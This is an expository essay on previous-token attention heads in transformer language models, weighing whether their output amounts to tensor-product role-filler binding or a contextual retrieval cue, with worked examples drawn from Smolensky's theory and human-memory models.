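# Previous-token information in transformers as role-filler binding

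## What a previous-token head does, and what binding means

A previous-token head is a small part of a transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind systems such as ChatGPT. For each word in a text, it copies information about the previous word into the model's running record for the current one. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic worked out in 2021 what such heads contribute in very small models, and others have since found them in larger ones. The operation resembles variable binding, which cognitive scientists discussed long before transformers existed. Variable binding means representing which item fills which place, not just which items are present. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on what the head computes and what "binding" means.

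### The residual stream and the attention head

Transformers work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the standard description of this process. Each position in the text has one running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Whatever a layer adds stays unless a later layer cancels it, so the vector at one position can hold information about several tokens at once. The stream has room for this because it has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head typically works with 64 or 128.

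Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. Each performs two operations, and the arithmetic keeps them apart.

The head first computes how much to attend to each position up to and including the current one. If *x* is the vector at the current position (which supplies the "query"), *y* is the vector at one of these positions (which supplies the "key"), and *Q* is the head's QK matrix, the score for the pair is *x*ᵀ*Qy*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then computes what to copy. It multiplies each *y* by its OV matrix, averages the results using the weights, and adds the average to the current position's stream.

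Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment to show how cleanly a head's attention pattern can be separated from the information it moves. They imagine running the model once to record all the attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In a model with only attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. In a previous-token head, the QK matrix makes the head attend to the preceding token, and the OV matrix determines the form in which that token is copied. A head applies the same OV matrix to every position it attends to.

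### How a head finds the position one back

The score *x*ᵀ*Qy* has no term for token order. If the vectors held only token identities, two copies of the same word would get the same score wherever they appeared, and no head could reliably prefer the nearer one. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) use repeated tokens as a counterexample to prove that a head without any position encoding cannot learn the previous-token pattern. The model therefore needs some source of position information, which designers have provided in different ways.

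The oldest way to encode position is to add a position vector to each token's vector at the start, one for "first", one for "second" and so on. A head can then learn a QK matrix that gives a high score whenever the key's position vector comes just before the query's. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny transformer of this type and multiplied out its weights to get a table of the first head's score for every pair of positions. A single line just off the diagonal dominates the table, which means that each position attends to the one before it. As a side effect, the head copies the earlier token's position vector along with its identity, because both are in the same residual stream.

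The models that Elhage and colleagues studied added sinusoidal position signals only to the queries and keys, which kept position out of the residual stream. Shifting these signals by one position rotates them, and the QK matrix can learn that rotation.

Rotary encoding, which models such as Llama 3 and Gemma use, builds rotation into the attention head. The head splits its query and key vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the dot product of a query and a key only through the distance between their tokens. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to roughly one ten-thousandth of a radian.

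Barbero and colleagues show how to build a previous-token head from these rotations. Every key is the same vector, and every query is that vector turned back by one step. After the rotations, the query at any position lines up exactly with the key one place earlier. The fast pairs provide nearly all of the contrast between that key and its neighbors. Two places back, the fastest pair is already a full radian out of line, which cuts its contribution almost by half, while the slowest pair contributes almost as much as before. The fastest pair comes nearly full circle after about six tokens, so a head needs several speeds to avoid false matches further back. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, Barbero and colleagues found a first-layer head that relies on the highest frequencies in this way and attends to the previous token, apparently regardless of its meaning.

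Some previous-token heads depend on content as well as position. In the same model, Barbero and colleagues found a head that attends to the previous token only when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) finds a role for content even in H4.11, which researchers classify as a plain previous-token head. The paper breaks the head's weights into components and examines its attention from "went" back to "John". Some of the components that contribute strongly respond to names and to words that follow a name, and removing the strong contributors suppresses the previous-token pattern for this pair. This is only one head and one pair of words, but it is a reason not to assume that attention to the previous token always depends on position alone.

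### The two-head circuit

The best-understood use of copying the previous token forward is in a two-head circuit that lets a model repeat a pattern it has seen once. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, B is a good guess for the next token.

Let *a* and *b* be the vectors of tokens A and B, and let *W* be the OV matrix of the previous-token head. We ignore position signals. Initially, B's position holds *b*, and the later occurrence of A holds *a*. In the first layer, the previous-token head at B's position attends to A, one position back, and adds *Wa*, the OV image of A, so B's position then holds *b* + *Wa*.

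At the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, computes its query from *a*. The key at B's position comes from *b* + *Wa*, so the score there includes the term *a*ᵀ*QWa*, where *Q* is now the induction head's own QK matrix. Training shapes *Q* and *W* so that this term is large when its two vectors represent the same token, and small otherwise. The induction head therefore attends to B because of the token before it rather than because of B itself. Its OV matrix copies *b* to the final position, and the model's output layer then gives B a higher probability.

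Elhage and colleagues describe the induction head as comparing the current token with keys shifted forward by one position, so the best match is at the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. They call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys. An earlier head's output can also enter a later head's queries (Q-composition) or the values it copies (V-composition).

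The trained model of Muşat and colleagues shows this in its weights about as directly as any result so far. It had two layers with one head each and a vocabulary of 32 tokens, and it was trained to recall which label had followed a given item. In the second head's table of scores, the dominant line pairs each token with the first head's image of the same token, which is the match between *a* and *Wa*. For a simplified version of the model, they proved that training can change only 19 quantities. In practice, three of them grew large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another matches the query with the stored item, and the third outputs the label. Training only those three produced the same mechanism slightly sooner. The task was artificial and the model tiny, so the result shows what gradient descent settles on in isolation but doesn't establish what a large model does.

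*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's probability. This test is demanding because stored knowledge about which words go together cannot help. The rule works for any tokens A and B, which is one reason people describe the circuit in terms of variables.

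### Why the circuit needs two layers

Before any head acts, the vectors at B and the second A share no token information, so an induction head in the first layer would have nothing to match. Some step must first copy A's identity to B's position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, so that step must happen in a layer before the induction head's.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that no single-layer transformer can do induction unless it is enormous. In their proof, Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants to learn one of them. Alice and Bob write a sequence together in which a marker precedes each bit. Bob chooses the markers, putting a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before every other bit. The sequence ends with another question mark, so a model that can do induction will predict the bit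 Bob wants next.

But in a single layer, each position's score and content depend only on that position's own token and place. Alice's bits therefore contribute only one weighted average and one total to each head, which she could send to Bob in a short message. The length of that message grows with the product of the number of heads, the width of the vectors and the numerical precision. Alice must send at least as many bits as her string contains, so this product has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

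This limit applies only to the standard design. Olsson and colleagues also trained models with a "smeared key", which mixes each token's key with the previous token's key, and there even one-layer models formed induction heads. The smeared key supplied the information that a previous-token head would otherwise provide. Induction therefore requires the shift by one place, but a previous-token head isn't the only way to produce it.

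Newer experiments also find previous-token heads in an earlier layer than induction heads. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) follows a small transformer through training on a task of this type. At step 120 no head shows either pattern. By step 200, when the error has dropped, first-layer heads have become previous-token heads and second-layer heads have become induction heads. Single-layer versions fail at the task. Larger models can have more previous-token heads. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identifies eight or nine, rather than one, in each of three models with around a billion active parameters. It reports that induction falls to zero or close to it without them, though induction was already weak in these models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in the small two-layer model and adds that the mechanism becomes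 more complex with more layers.

### The write is a mixture

The previous-token head described so far is an idealised one that puts all its attention on the previous token. The head that Elhage and colleagues first described attended mainly to the previous token, but also, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the token two back.

The head has only one OV matrix, so it encodes every token it attends to in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights were 0.8 for one back and 0.1 for each of the others. After "the old dog", the head would add 0.8 *W*(old) + 0.1 *W*(dog) + 0.1 *W*(the) to the position of "dog". Apart from the weights, nothing in this vector marks "old" as the word one back and "the" as the word two back. A later head that selects the strongest match will usually get the right answer, but anyone who says that the head writes one token into the slot "the token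 before me" has to account for the other two.

This spread of attention may even be useful. A later correction to the 2021 paper, which fixed a software bug behind one of its diagrams, showed that two of the induction heads also drew on another first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already suggested that heads that attend slightly further back let an induction head match a stretch of context longer than a single word. If that is right, the spread helps the model find good matches and isn't just a result of imperfect training. The spread also varies between models, and the Gemma head that Barbero and colleagues examined looks much closer to an ideal previous-token head.

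### The binding problem

If a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors of its words, the order of the words doesn't affect the sum. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then get the same vector, cats + chase + dogs, although they describe different events. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use this example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The same problem affects 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, or "if P then Q" and "if Q then P". It is a case of what cognitive scientists have called the binding problem since the 1980s, which is the problem of how a network, usually the brain, keeps track of which pieces of information belong together.

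A *role* is a slot in a structure, such as "subject", "object" or "the token before me". A *filler* is the item that occupies a role. *Binding* means representing which filler occupies which role, so that "cats" as a subject is represented differently from "cats" as an object. *Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role from the combined representation.

A network could tell the two sentences apart without representing roles and fillers separately. It might have one vector for "cats-as-subject" and an unrelated vector for "cats-as-object", and likewise for every other word. McCoy and colleagues doubt that language models work this way, because the models would need a separate vector for every combination of word and position. They favour a systematic scheme, the tensor product representation, which multiplies each filler vector by a role vector and adds up the products. "Binding" normally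 refers to a systematic scheme, in which the same word is recognisable in different roles and the same role is recognisable with different words in it.

A transformer avoids the crudest form of the problem because it keeps a separate vector for each position, but the problem returns within a single vector when a head adds information from another position. After an ideal previous-token head acts, the vector at "chase" is chase + *W*(cats) in the first sentence and chase + *W*(dogs) in the second, so this vector alone is enough to distinguish the sentences. If the head added the earlier word's vector without applying the matrix *W*, then "dogs" after "chase" and "chase" after "dogs" would both give chase + dogs, losing the order. With *W*, the first gives dogs + *W*(chase) and the second gives chase + *W*(dogs). Later layers can distinguish these as long as *W* makes the transformed vectors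 different enough from the originals.

The previous-token head solves a small version of the cats-and-dogs problem by marking one word as having come before another, in a form that a later head can use. On the tensor-product view, this is variable binding, with the earlier token's vector as the filler and "the token before me" as its role. The OV matrix serves as the role, and adding the result to the stream combines the two. On the context-cue view, B's vector has merely gained a description of its surroundings, which helps a later head find B but fills no slot. Defenders of synchrony hold that binding requires a temporary tag that links two items, such as neurons firing in step, and they would look for one here in addition to any fixed matrix. The classical objection is that a sum of vectors does not contain its parts as a sentence contains its words, so nothing the head writes counts as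 a structure with constituents until someone shows that the model processes those parts as units.

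## The case that it is tensor-product binding

The claim that a previous-token head binds a variable rests on the tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, developed it in the late 1980s to explain how a neural network could represent strings, trees and sentences using only patterns of activity. The output of a previous-token head fits this representation so easily that we need a separate argument that the fit is useful.

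### Smolensky's construction

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, starts by listing a structure's fillers and the roles they occupy, a step he calls role decomposition. One of his examples is the string "aba". If *r*₁ is the role of being first, *r*₂ of being second and so on, its bindings are a in *r*₁, b in *r*₂ and a in *r*₃. Because the roles carry all the information about order, he can combine the bindings by addition, which ignores the order in which they are listed.

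Each binding needs a vector of its own. Smolensky gives the filler a vector *f* and the role a vector *r*, and represents the binding by the tensor product *f*⊗*r*, which contains every product of one entry of *f* with one entry of *r*. It amounts to one copy of *f* for each entry of *r*, scaled by that entry. If *f* = (2, 1) and *r* = (1, 3), then *f*⊗*r* = (2, 1, 6, 3). Adding up the bindings for "aba" gives

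*a*⊗*r*₁ + *b*⊗*r*₂ + *a*⊗*r*₃.

The sum of the bare letter vectors would have been 2*a* + *b*, which is also the sum for "aab" and "baa".

Many networks of the time handled order in a cruder way. NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written English, had seven separate pools of units, one for the letter it was pronouncing and one for each of the three letters on either side. Smolensky's *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987) points out that such pools rigidly limit the length of the string and cannot express similarity between roles. But it also shows that they are a special case of tensor-product binding. If the role vector *r* is all zeros except for a single 1, *f*⊗*r* is a copy of the filler *f* in one pool and zeros everywhere else. Smolensky calls this a role register, and it is the version that looks most like a transformer.

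### Unbinding

Adding the bindings together is harmless only if the fillers can be recovered from the sum. For each role, Smolensky looks for an unbinding vector *u* whose dot product is one with that role's vector and zero with every other role's vector. Applying the unbinding vector for *r*₂ to the sum above multiplies *b* by one and both copies of *a* by zero, which leaves exactly *b*. He proves that this method recovers every filler if each role has only one filler and the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

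A simpler method uses the role vector itself in place of *u*. If the role vectors are at right angles, this returns the correct filler up to a scaling factor. Otherwise the result also includes some of each wrong filler, which Smolensky calls an intrusion. When the role vectors have equal length, the size of each intrusion relative to the correct filler is the cosine of the angle between the two fillers' roles.

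A network can even have more roles than dimensions, but the bindings then leak into one another. Smolensky finds that if role vectors are drawn at random in *N* dimensions, the average leak is proportional to 1/√*N*. With 64 dimensions, his formula allows about eleven bindings before the total leakage equals the signal. He considers this estimate very conservative because it adds up the sizes of the leaks, while in practice leaks of opposite sign partly cancel.

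The product treats fillers and roles alike, so one can also use a filler to recover its role. For "aba", doing this with the filler a gives *r*₁ + *r*₃, the sum of the roles for its two positions.

### From the tensor product to the head

McCoy and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the scheme. They apply a fixed linear map to the summed tensor products and add a constant vector, since a network can stretch or rotate its vectors without disturbing the structure in them. We call the map *L* and omit the constant.

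Write ρ₁, ρ₂, …, ρₘ for the entries of a role vector *r*. The tensor product *f*⊗*r* then consists of the copies ρ₁*f*, ρ₂*f* and so on. The linear map multiplies *f* in each copy by its own block of weights, *L*₁, *L*₂, …, *L*ₘ, and adds the results:

*L*(*f*⊗*r*) = (ρ₁*L*₁ + ρ₂*L*₂ + … + ρₘ*L*ₘ) *f*.

The filler does not appear inside the bracket, so for any given role the bracket is a fixed matrix, *M*ᵣ. Binding a filler to that role and then applying *L* is the same as multiplying the filler by *M*ᵣ. A structure with several bindings gives a sum of these products.

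An ideal previous-token head produces a sum of this kind. If *t*(*i*) is the vector of the token at position *i* and *W* is the head's OV matrix, the stream at that position after the head has acted is

*x*(*i*) = *t*(*i*) + *W* *t*(*i*−1).

The two roles are "this token" and "the previous token". The first role's matrix is the identity, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the second's is *W*. We can express the sum using a tensor product by giving the roles the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and letting the two blocks of *L* be the identity and *W*. The stream then holds exactly a linearly transformed tensor product representation of the last two tokens.

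The tensor-product description applies to the vector and does not specify how the network produced it. In the networks that Smolensky drew, special units multiply the activity of a filler unit by the activity of a role unit. A previous-token head contains no such multiplication, and no activity vector in it stands for "the token before me". That role exists only in the weights, which are fixed when training ends. McCoy and colleagues likewise say that their results concern the structure of a network's finished vectors, not the process that builds them. Smolensky himself described his versions of symbolic operations as mathematical relations between patterns of activity, which a network need not carry out step by step.

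### The head acting on a whole text

The same structure appears when we consider all positions at once. Elhage and colleagues write the effect of a head on an entire text as a single tensor product, *A*⊗*W*. *A* is the matrix of attention weights, which mixes information across positions, and *W* acts on the vector at each position separately. For an ideal previous-token head, *A* is a shift matrix, with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it moves the content of each position to the next one.

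Before the head acts, the streams for the text "aba" hold *a*, *b* and *a* at three separate positions. This is Smolensky's string again, with position as the role and a register for each role. The head adds

*Wa*⊗*r*₂ + *Wb*⊗*r*₃.

The first letter has no letter before it, so a real head must attend to something else there, often a marker at the start of the text. This doesn't affect the argument.

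Smolensky analysed almost the same shift as an operation on a stack, a list that programs extend and shorten at one end. Pushing a new item onto the stack moves every filler from its role *r*ᵢ to *r*ᵢ₊₁, and popping the item off moves them back. He proved that popping is a linear map and that pushing is a linear map plus a constant. In each case, the change of roles is the same whatever the fillers are. The previous-token head shifts fillers as a push does, but it leaves the original string in place and applies *W* to the shifted copy, which keeps each copied letter distinct from the letter already in that position.

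The transformer thus has roles at two levels. The architecture supplies position in the text by keeping a separate vector for every position, so the model doesn't have to learn this role. It must learn the role "one back", because only the trained weights can keep two tokens apart inside one vector.

### A worked example in four dimensions

Suppose the residual stream has four dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. Dimensions 1 and 2 hold the current token, with (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. The head copies the previous token into dimensions 3 and 4 using the same code.

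After the text "A B", the stream at B is (0, 1, 1, 0). After "B A", the stream at A is (1, 0, 0, 1). Adding the bare token vectors would give (1, 1, 0, 0) both times. Unbinding is trivial here because the last two numbers encode the previous token. In Smolensky's terms, "this token" and "one back" have orthogonal role vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

The two subspaces overlap if the vector for "one back" is changed to (0.6, 0.8). The head then writes 0.6 of the previous token into dimensions 1 and 2 and 0.8 of it into dimensions 3 and 4, so the stream after "A B" becomes (0.6, 1, 0.8, 0). Reading out the previous token with the role vector now gives (1, 0.6), which is A plus 0.6 of B. This intrusion of 0.6 equals the cosine of the angle between the roles, which matches the formula for intrusions.

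The correct unbinding vector, (0, 1.25), still removes the leak. Using it means reading only dimensions 3 and 4 and multiplying by 1.25, which returns (1, 0), or A. If the roles overlap completely, so that both have the vector (1, 0), no correct unbinding vector exists.

| Vector for "one back" | Stream after "A B" | Stream after "B A" | Reading with the role vector, after "A B" | Reading with the exact unbinding vector, after "A B" |
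|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1, 0.8, 0) | (1, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1) | none exists |

As the overlap becomes nearly complete, exact unbinding is still possible in theory but becomes more sensitive to noise. If the head wrote only 0.01 of the previous token into dimensions 3 and 4, the unbinding vector would have to multiply by 100, which would also amplify any noise in those dimensions 100 times.

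The example is easier than a real model because its two fillers, with two numbers each, fit exactly into four dimensions. In a real model, each token's vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so two token vectors have twice as many numbers as the stream can hold. Linearly independent role vectors guarantee exact unbinding from the full tensor product, but applying *L* afterwards may lose information. Exact linear unbinding is possible only if token vectors stay within part of the stream and *W* maps that part one-to-one into directions that token vectors don't use.

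There is some evidence that models leave room for this. Elhage and colleagues found that in models with wide streams, the token vectors mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for later layers. But they also calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer of the usual proportions, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so competition for the free dimensions is heavy. Partial overlap, as in the middle row of the table, is therefore more likely than clean separation. These observations date from 2021, and current models may divide the space differently.

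### Heads that attend to more than one token

With role vectors, we can also state exactly what goes wrong when a head spreads its attention. The head in the earlier illustration gives a weight of 0.8 to the token one back and 0.1 each to the current token and the token two back. After "the old dog", the stream at "dog" contains the vector for "dog" plus *W* applied to the weighted mixture of all three tokens' vectors.

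Fillers still reach this vector by only two routes, directly and through *W*. If each role vector lists how much of its filler arrives by each route, "this token" has the vector (1, 0.1), "one back" has (0, 0.8) and "two back" has (0, 0.1). The vectors for "one back" and "two back" point in the same direction, so the role vectors are not linearly independent and Smolensky's theorem no longer applies.

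The vector (−0.125, 1.25) unbinds "one back" with only a small error. It returns "old" plus 0.125 of "the", and it cancels "dog" completely because "dog" also arrives by the direct route. No unbinding vector can remove "the" while keeping "old", since the head applies the same matrix to both words. A defender of the tensor-product view can define the role as "just before me, mostly one back", with a weighted blend of tokens as its filler. This is coherent, but it gives up the idea that the slot contains exactly one token.

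### What a narrow head can carry

The small width of an attention head also limits what it can copy. The OV matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, one that compresses the stream vector to the width of the head and one that expands the result to full length. Elhage and colleagues give typical head widths of between a tenth and a hundredth of the stream's width. Suppose the stream has 4,096 dimensions and the head has 128. Everything the head copies has to pass through 128 numbers, so the previous position's vector could change in at least 3,968 independent directions without affecting what the head writes.

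The filler of "the token before me" is therefore, in general, a compressed image of the earlier token's vector, and unbinding can recover at most the part that the head preserves. If two tokens' vectors differ only in directions that the head discards, their images are identical, and no later layer can use the head's output to tell them apart.

This is less serious if a later layer only has to identify the token. A 64-dimensional space has room for only 64 linearly independent vectors, but it can hold 50,000 vectors that are not too close together. If the token images were random vectors of equal length, the average overlap between two of them would be about 0.1 by Smolensky's formula. The closest of 50,000 other tokens to a given token would have an overlap of about 0.5, compared with 1 for the token itself. An induction head that looks for the best match could work with that margin, but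 a process that needed the exact contents of the earlier vector could not.

Trained images are not random, and similar words may well lie much closer together than these figures suggest. But a model can use several heads. If eight heads in one layer each attend to the previous token, their summed output is equivalent to that of a single matrix with up to eight times the capacity one head has. The eight or nine previous-token heads that *Spectral Probe-Circuits* counted may therefore together carry more of the token than any one of them can, or they may just copy the same information several times.

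Narrowness does help binding in one way. A head that writes into only 64 or 128 directions can easily avoid overlap with the directions that hold other information, and such overlap spoils unbinding.

### Variables as subspaces

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) reached a similar view by building transformers by hand. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, they studied how a transformer could fill in a template of meaningless symbols after a single example. Their Transformer Production Framework lets a programmer write rules of the form "if this condition holds, set that variable", and a compiler turns each rule into the weights of an attention layer.

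The framework treats the residual stream at each position as a list of variables with their values. Each variable has its own subspace, and the vector in that subspace is the variable's current value. Comparing queries with keys checks a rule's condition, and the vector that attention brings back carries out the rule's action. Smolensky and colleagues point out that this layout is a tensor product representation in which the variables are roles and the values are fillers.

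One of the first rules they compile is a previous-token head, which sets a variable called prev_symbol. Each position's query encodes the preceding position number, each key encodes its own position number, and the matching position returns its symbol and position number. The OV matrix copies the "symbol" subspace into the "prev_symbol" subspace, and the position number into a separate subspace. A given symbol has the same code in the "symbol" and "prev_symbol" subspaces, so a later layer can directly compare the current symbol at one position with the previous symbol at another. An induction head makes this comparison, and so does ContField, the framework's rule for continuing a phrase.

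In the hand-built network, attention selects a single position that matches exactly, and a variable's new value overwrites its old one, whereas an ordinary attention head blends positions and adds its output to what is already there. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what transformers can compute, not what they learn. The construction shows that a transformer can work by treating the previous token as a variable, but not that any trained model does so.

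They also expect trained models to spread variables over all the dimensions rather than keep them in separate blocks. Rotating the whole stream, along with all the weights that read from it and write to it, doesn't change the model's outputs. After such a rotation, the four-dimensional example would have no coordinates reserved for the previous token, but unbinding would work just as well. A search for individual coordinates that represent the previous token could therefore miss the variable, because it would occupy a subspace at an angle to the axes.

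### Binding by matrix multiplication

Gallant and Okaywe proposed in 2013 using multiplication by a matrix as the binding operation. This describes the previous-token head more directly than the tensor product does, because the head's role is represented by a matrix and there is no role vector.

For a fixed set of roles, the two descriptions are interchangeable. Given *L*, every role vector determines a matrix, and any set of matrices can be used as the blocks of *L*. With fillers of 1,000 numbers and ten independent roles, a full tensor product has 10,000 numbers, while a sum of matrix products has only 1,000. No linear method can recover ten arbitrary fillers exactly from those 1,000 numbers.

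A filler can still be recovered approximately. If a role's matrix preserves lengths and angles, multiplying the sum by the matrix's transpose returns that role's filler plus a scrambled version of the other fillers. The scrambled part behaves like noise as long as the matrices for different roles are sufficiently unrelated. A narrow head's OV matrix discards most directions, so it cannot preserve all lengths and angles. Here too, multiplying by the transpose would return only the part of the token that the head had copied.

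Multiplying two role matrices can also give the matrix for a new role. If a previous-token head in a later layer copies what an earlier one wrote, the token two back arrives multiplied by the product of their OV matrices, which can act as the matrix for "two back". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. They suggest that virtual heads may explain why they often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back. However, virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they examined.

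### How much the fit shows

A sceptic can reverse the derivation to show that any sum of linear maps, with one matrix for each input, is a linearly transformed tensor product. Each input gets its own one-hot role vector, and the matrices become the blocks of *L*. This works even for sums that nobody would describe as binding, such as an average of the last ten token vectors, where all ten roles have the same matrix, or a formula that predicts tomorrow's temperature by weighting today's readings from two weather stations. Showing that an ideal previous-token head has this form therefore only confirms that a head with fixed attention is linear, which was clear from its design.

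For a single ideal head, the objection is correct. But the form is informative in a network that doesn't have it by design, because it rules out certain patterns. In McCoy and colleagues' example, which uses strings with left-to-right roles, the code for "QMZ" minus the code for "QS" plus the code for "VS" must equal the code for "VMZ". With two tokens, a given change to the previous token must change the vector by the same amount, whatever the current token is. In the four-dimensional example, changing the previous token from A to B always adds (0, 0, −1, 1).

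Real models can violate this requirement. *Weights Read and Write Features* found that the attention of H4.11 from "went" back to "John" depends partly on content. If the amount a head writes depends on both words together, changing one word no longer has a constant effect. Neurons in later layers can also respond to particular pairs of tokens. A model with an unrelated vector for every pair would not meet the requirement at all.

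This requirement is still weak. A network would meet it with two unrelated lookup tables, one for current tokens and one for previous tokens, so that "dog" in one role had nothing in common with "dog" in the other. Someone fitting a tensor product to this network might not notice, because a filler vector with twice as many dimensions could hold one table's entry in each half.

The tensor-product view must therefore claim that the roles are separable and reusable, in addition to claiming the form. Roles are separable if a fixed procedure can read the filler of one role regardless of what fills the other. The average of ten tokens fails this test, and so does the weather formula, which mixes two readings into a single number. A role is reusable if the same matrix binds every filler, including fillers not used to estimate it. To test this, one could estimate the matrix from how half the vocabulary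 appears in the previous-token role, then apply it to the ordinary vectors of the remaining tokens to predict how they appear there. Unrelated lookup tables would fail this test, as would the Gemma head that attends to the previous token only when it is an apostrophe, because that head stores only one filler. McCoy and colleagues use a method called DISCOVER to test trained language models on held-out combinations.

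A previous-token head is partly reusable by construction, because it applies the same OV matrix at every position. But that matrix may preserve some tokens well and nearly erase others, and later layers may alter what it wrote, so the head could still fail the test. A head that passed would have a systematic code from which one can recover the earlier token. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued against Smolensky that a filler can be recoverable without being a constituent, and their objection would still apply.

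## The case that it is a context cue, not a filled role

The tensor-product reading treats A as the filler in *b* + *Wa*, the vector at B's position. B could instead be the filler, with "comes after A" as its role. A third reading has no roles, and *Wa* is just a retrieval cue that helps a later head find B. The two-head circuit seems to support this third reading, because the induction head uses *Wa* only to determine where it attends, and then copies B forward.

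### Roles made of neighbours

Neural networks used contextual roles long before transformers. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, built a network that learned to turn "walk" into "walked" and "go" into "went". It coded each sound together with the sounds on either side, so "sing" became the triples boundary–s–i, s–i–ng and i–ng–boundary. Because 35 sounds give nearly 43,000 possible triples, Rumelhart and McClelland instead used 460 triples of phonetic features, such as "vowel" or "nasal". These are known as Wickelfeatures, after the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren.

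Smolensky showed that Wickelfeatures are a tensor product representation with an unusual choice of roles. In "weed", the vowel fills the role "between w and d", and the final d fills the role "between the vowel and the end of the word". Some authors call such a role a Wickelrole. These roles suit the English past tense, where the ending depends on the verb's last sound and not on how many sounds come before it. "Weed" gains a syllable, "buzz" gains a d sound and "bus" gains a t sound. But these roles also make some strings indistinguishable, such as "aaa" and "aaaa", which contain the same set of letters-in-context.

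The past-tense example favours contextual roles over absolute ones such as "third sound". It doesn't count against "one back", which is also relative.

A head in a language model cannot attend to later tokens, so it could supply only the left half of a Wickelrole, "comes after A". Its output also differs from what Smolensky's scheme would produce. That scheme binds B to this role by forming the product *b*⊗*a*, whose entries respond to combinations of features from the two tokens, while the head only adds *b* and *Wa*. We can still get this sum from a product by appending a 1 to each vector. The product of (*b*, 1) and (*a*, 1) contains *b*, *a* and all the pairwise products, and a linear map can keep *b*, apply *W* to *a* and discard the rest. Rumelhart and McClelland also discarded many product units, but all the units they kept responded to combinations, whereas none of the entries in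 the head's output do.

The two readings also overlap. The head builds every role of the form "comes after A", one for each of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, from the tokens' own vectors with a single matrix, so the roles are related. Smolensky allows a role to have structure, and he breaks "left of b" down into the relation "left of" and the item b. "Comes after A" likewise contains a smaller slot, "the token before", with A in it. He also shows that the three-way product of the relation and its two items is the same whether we describe it as a filler in a contextual role or as a relation between two items. Which token we call the filler then affects only the description, unless later parts of the network treat the two differently.

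### Context as a fading record

The retrieval-cue version has a worked-out model behind it, from research on human memory. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) compares induction heads with the contextual maintenance and retrieval (CMR) model, which explains how people recall a list of words when they can do so in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list, more often one that came after it than one that came before.

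CMR explains this with a context vector that drifts as words arrive. In its simplest form, the context after word *i* is

*c*(*i*) = ρ *c*(*i*−1) + β *f*(*i*),

where *f*(*i*) is the word's vector, β sets how much the new word counts, and ρ = √(1 − β²) keeps the context at length one. With β = 0.7, the context contains the latest word with a weight of 0.70, the word before it with 0.50 and the one before that with 0.36. The model stores each word together with the context that preceded it. At recall, the current context serves as the cue, and the model favours words whose stored contexts resemble it. If the cue is A alone, the word after A scores 0.70, the next one 0.50, and all the words before A score zero. Earlier words become candidates too if recalling A brings back some of the context that surrounded it during study.

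A previous-token head corresponds to the limiting case β = 1. The context before B is then just *a*, and CMR stores B with *a* as its cue. When A appears again, CMR compares *a* with the word before each studied word and returns B. An induction head makes the same match between *a* and *Wa*. Values of β below one resemble a head that spreads its attention over several earlier tokens. The resulting blend doesn't suit a slot meant to hold one token, but in CMR, context is meant to be a blend weighted towards recent words.

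CMR still uses binding, though. It stores a list in one matrix, which is the sum of the products of each word's vector and the vector of the context before it. Smolensky pointed out that a matrix of associations built this way is formally identical to a tensor product representation. The retrieval cue in CMR is therefore a role, and the word it retrieves is the filler.

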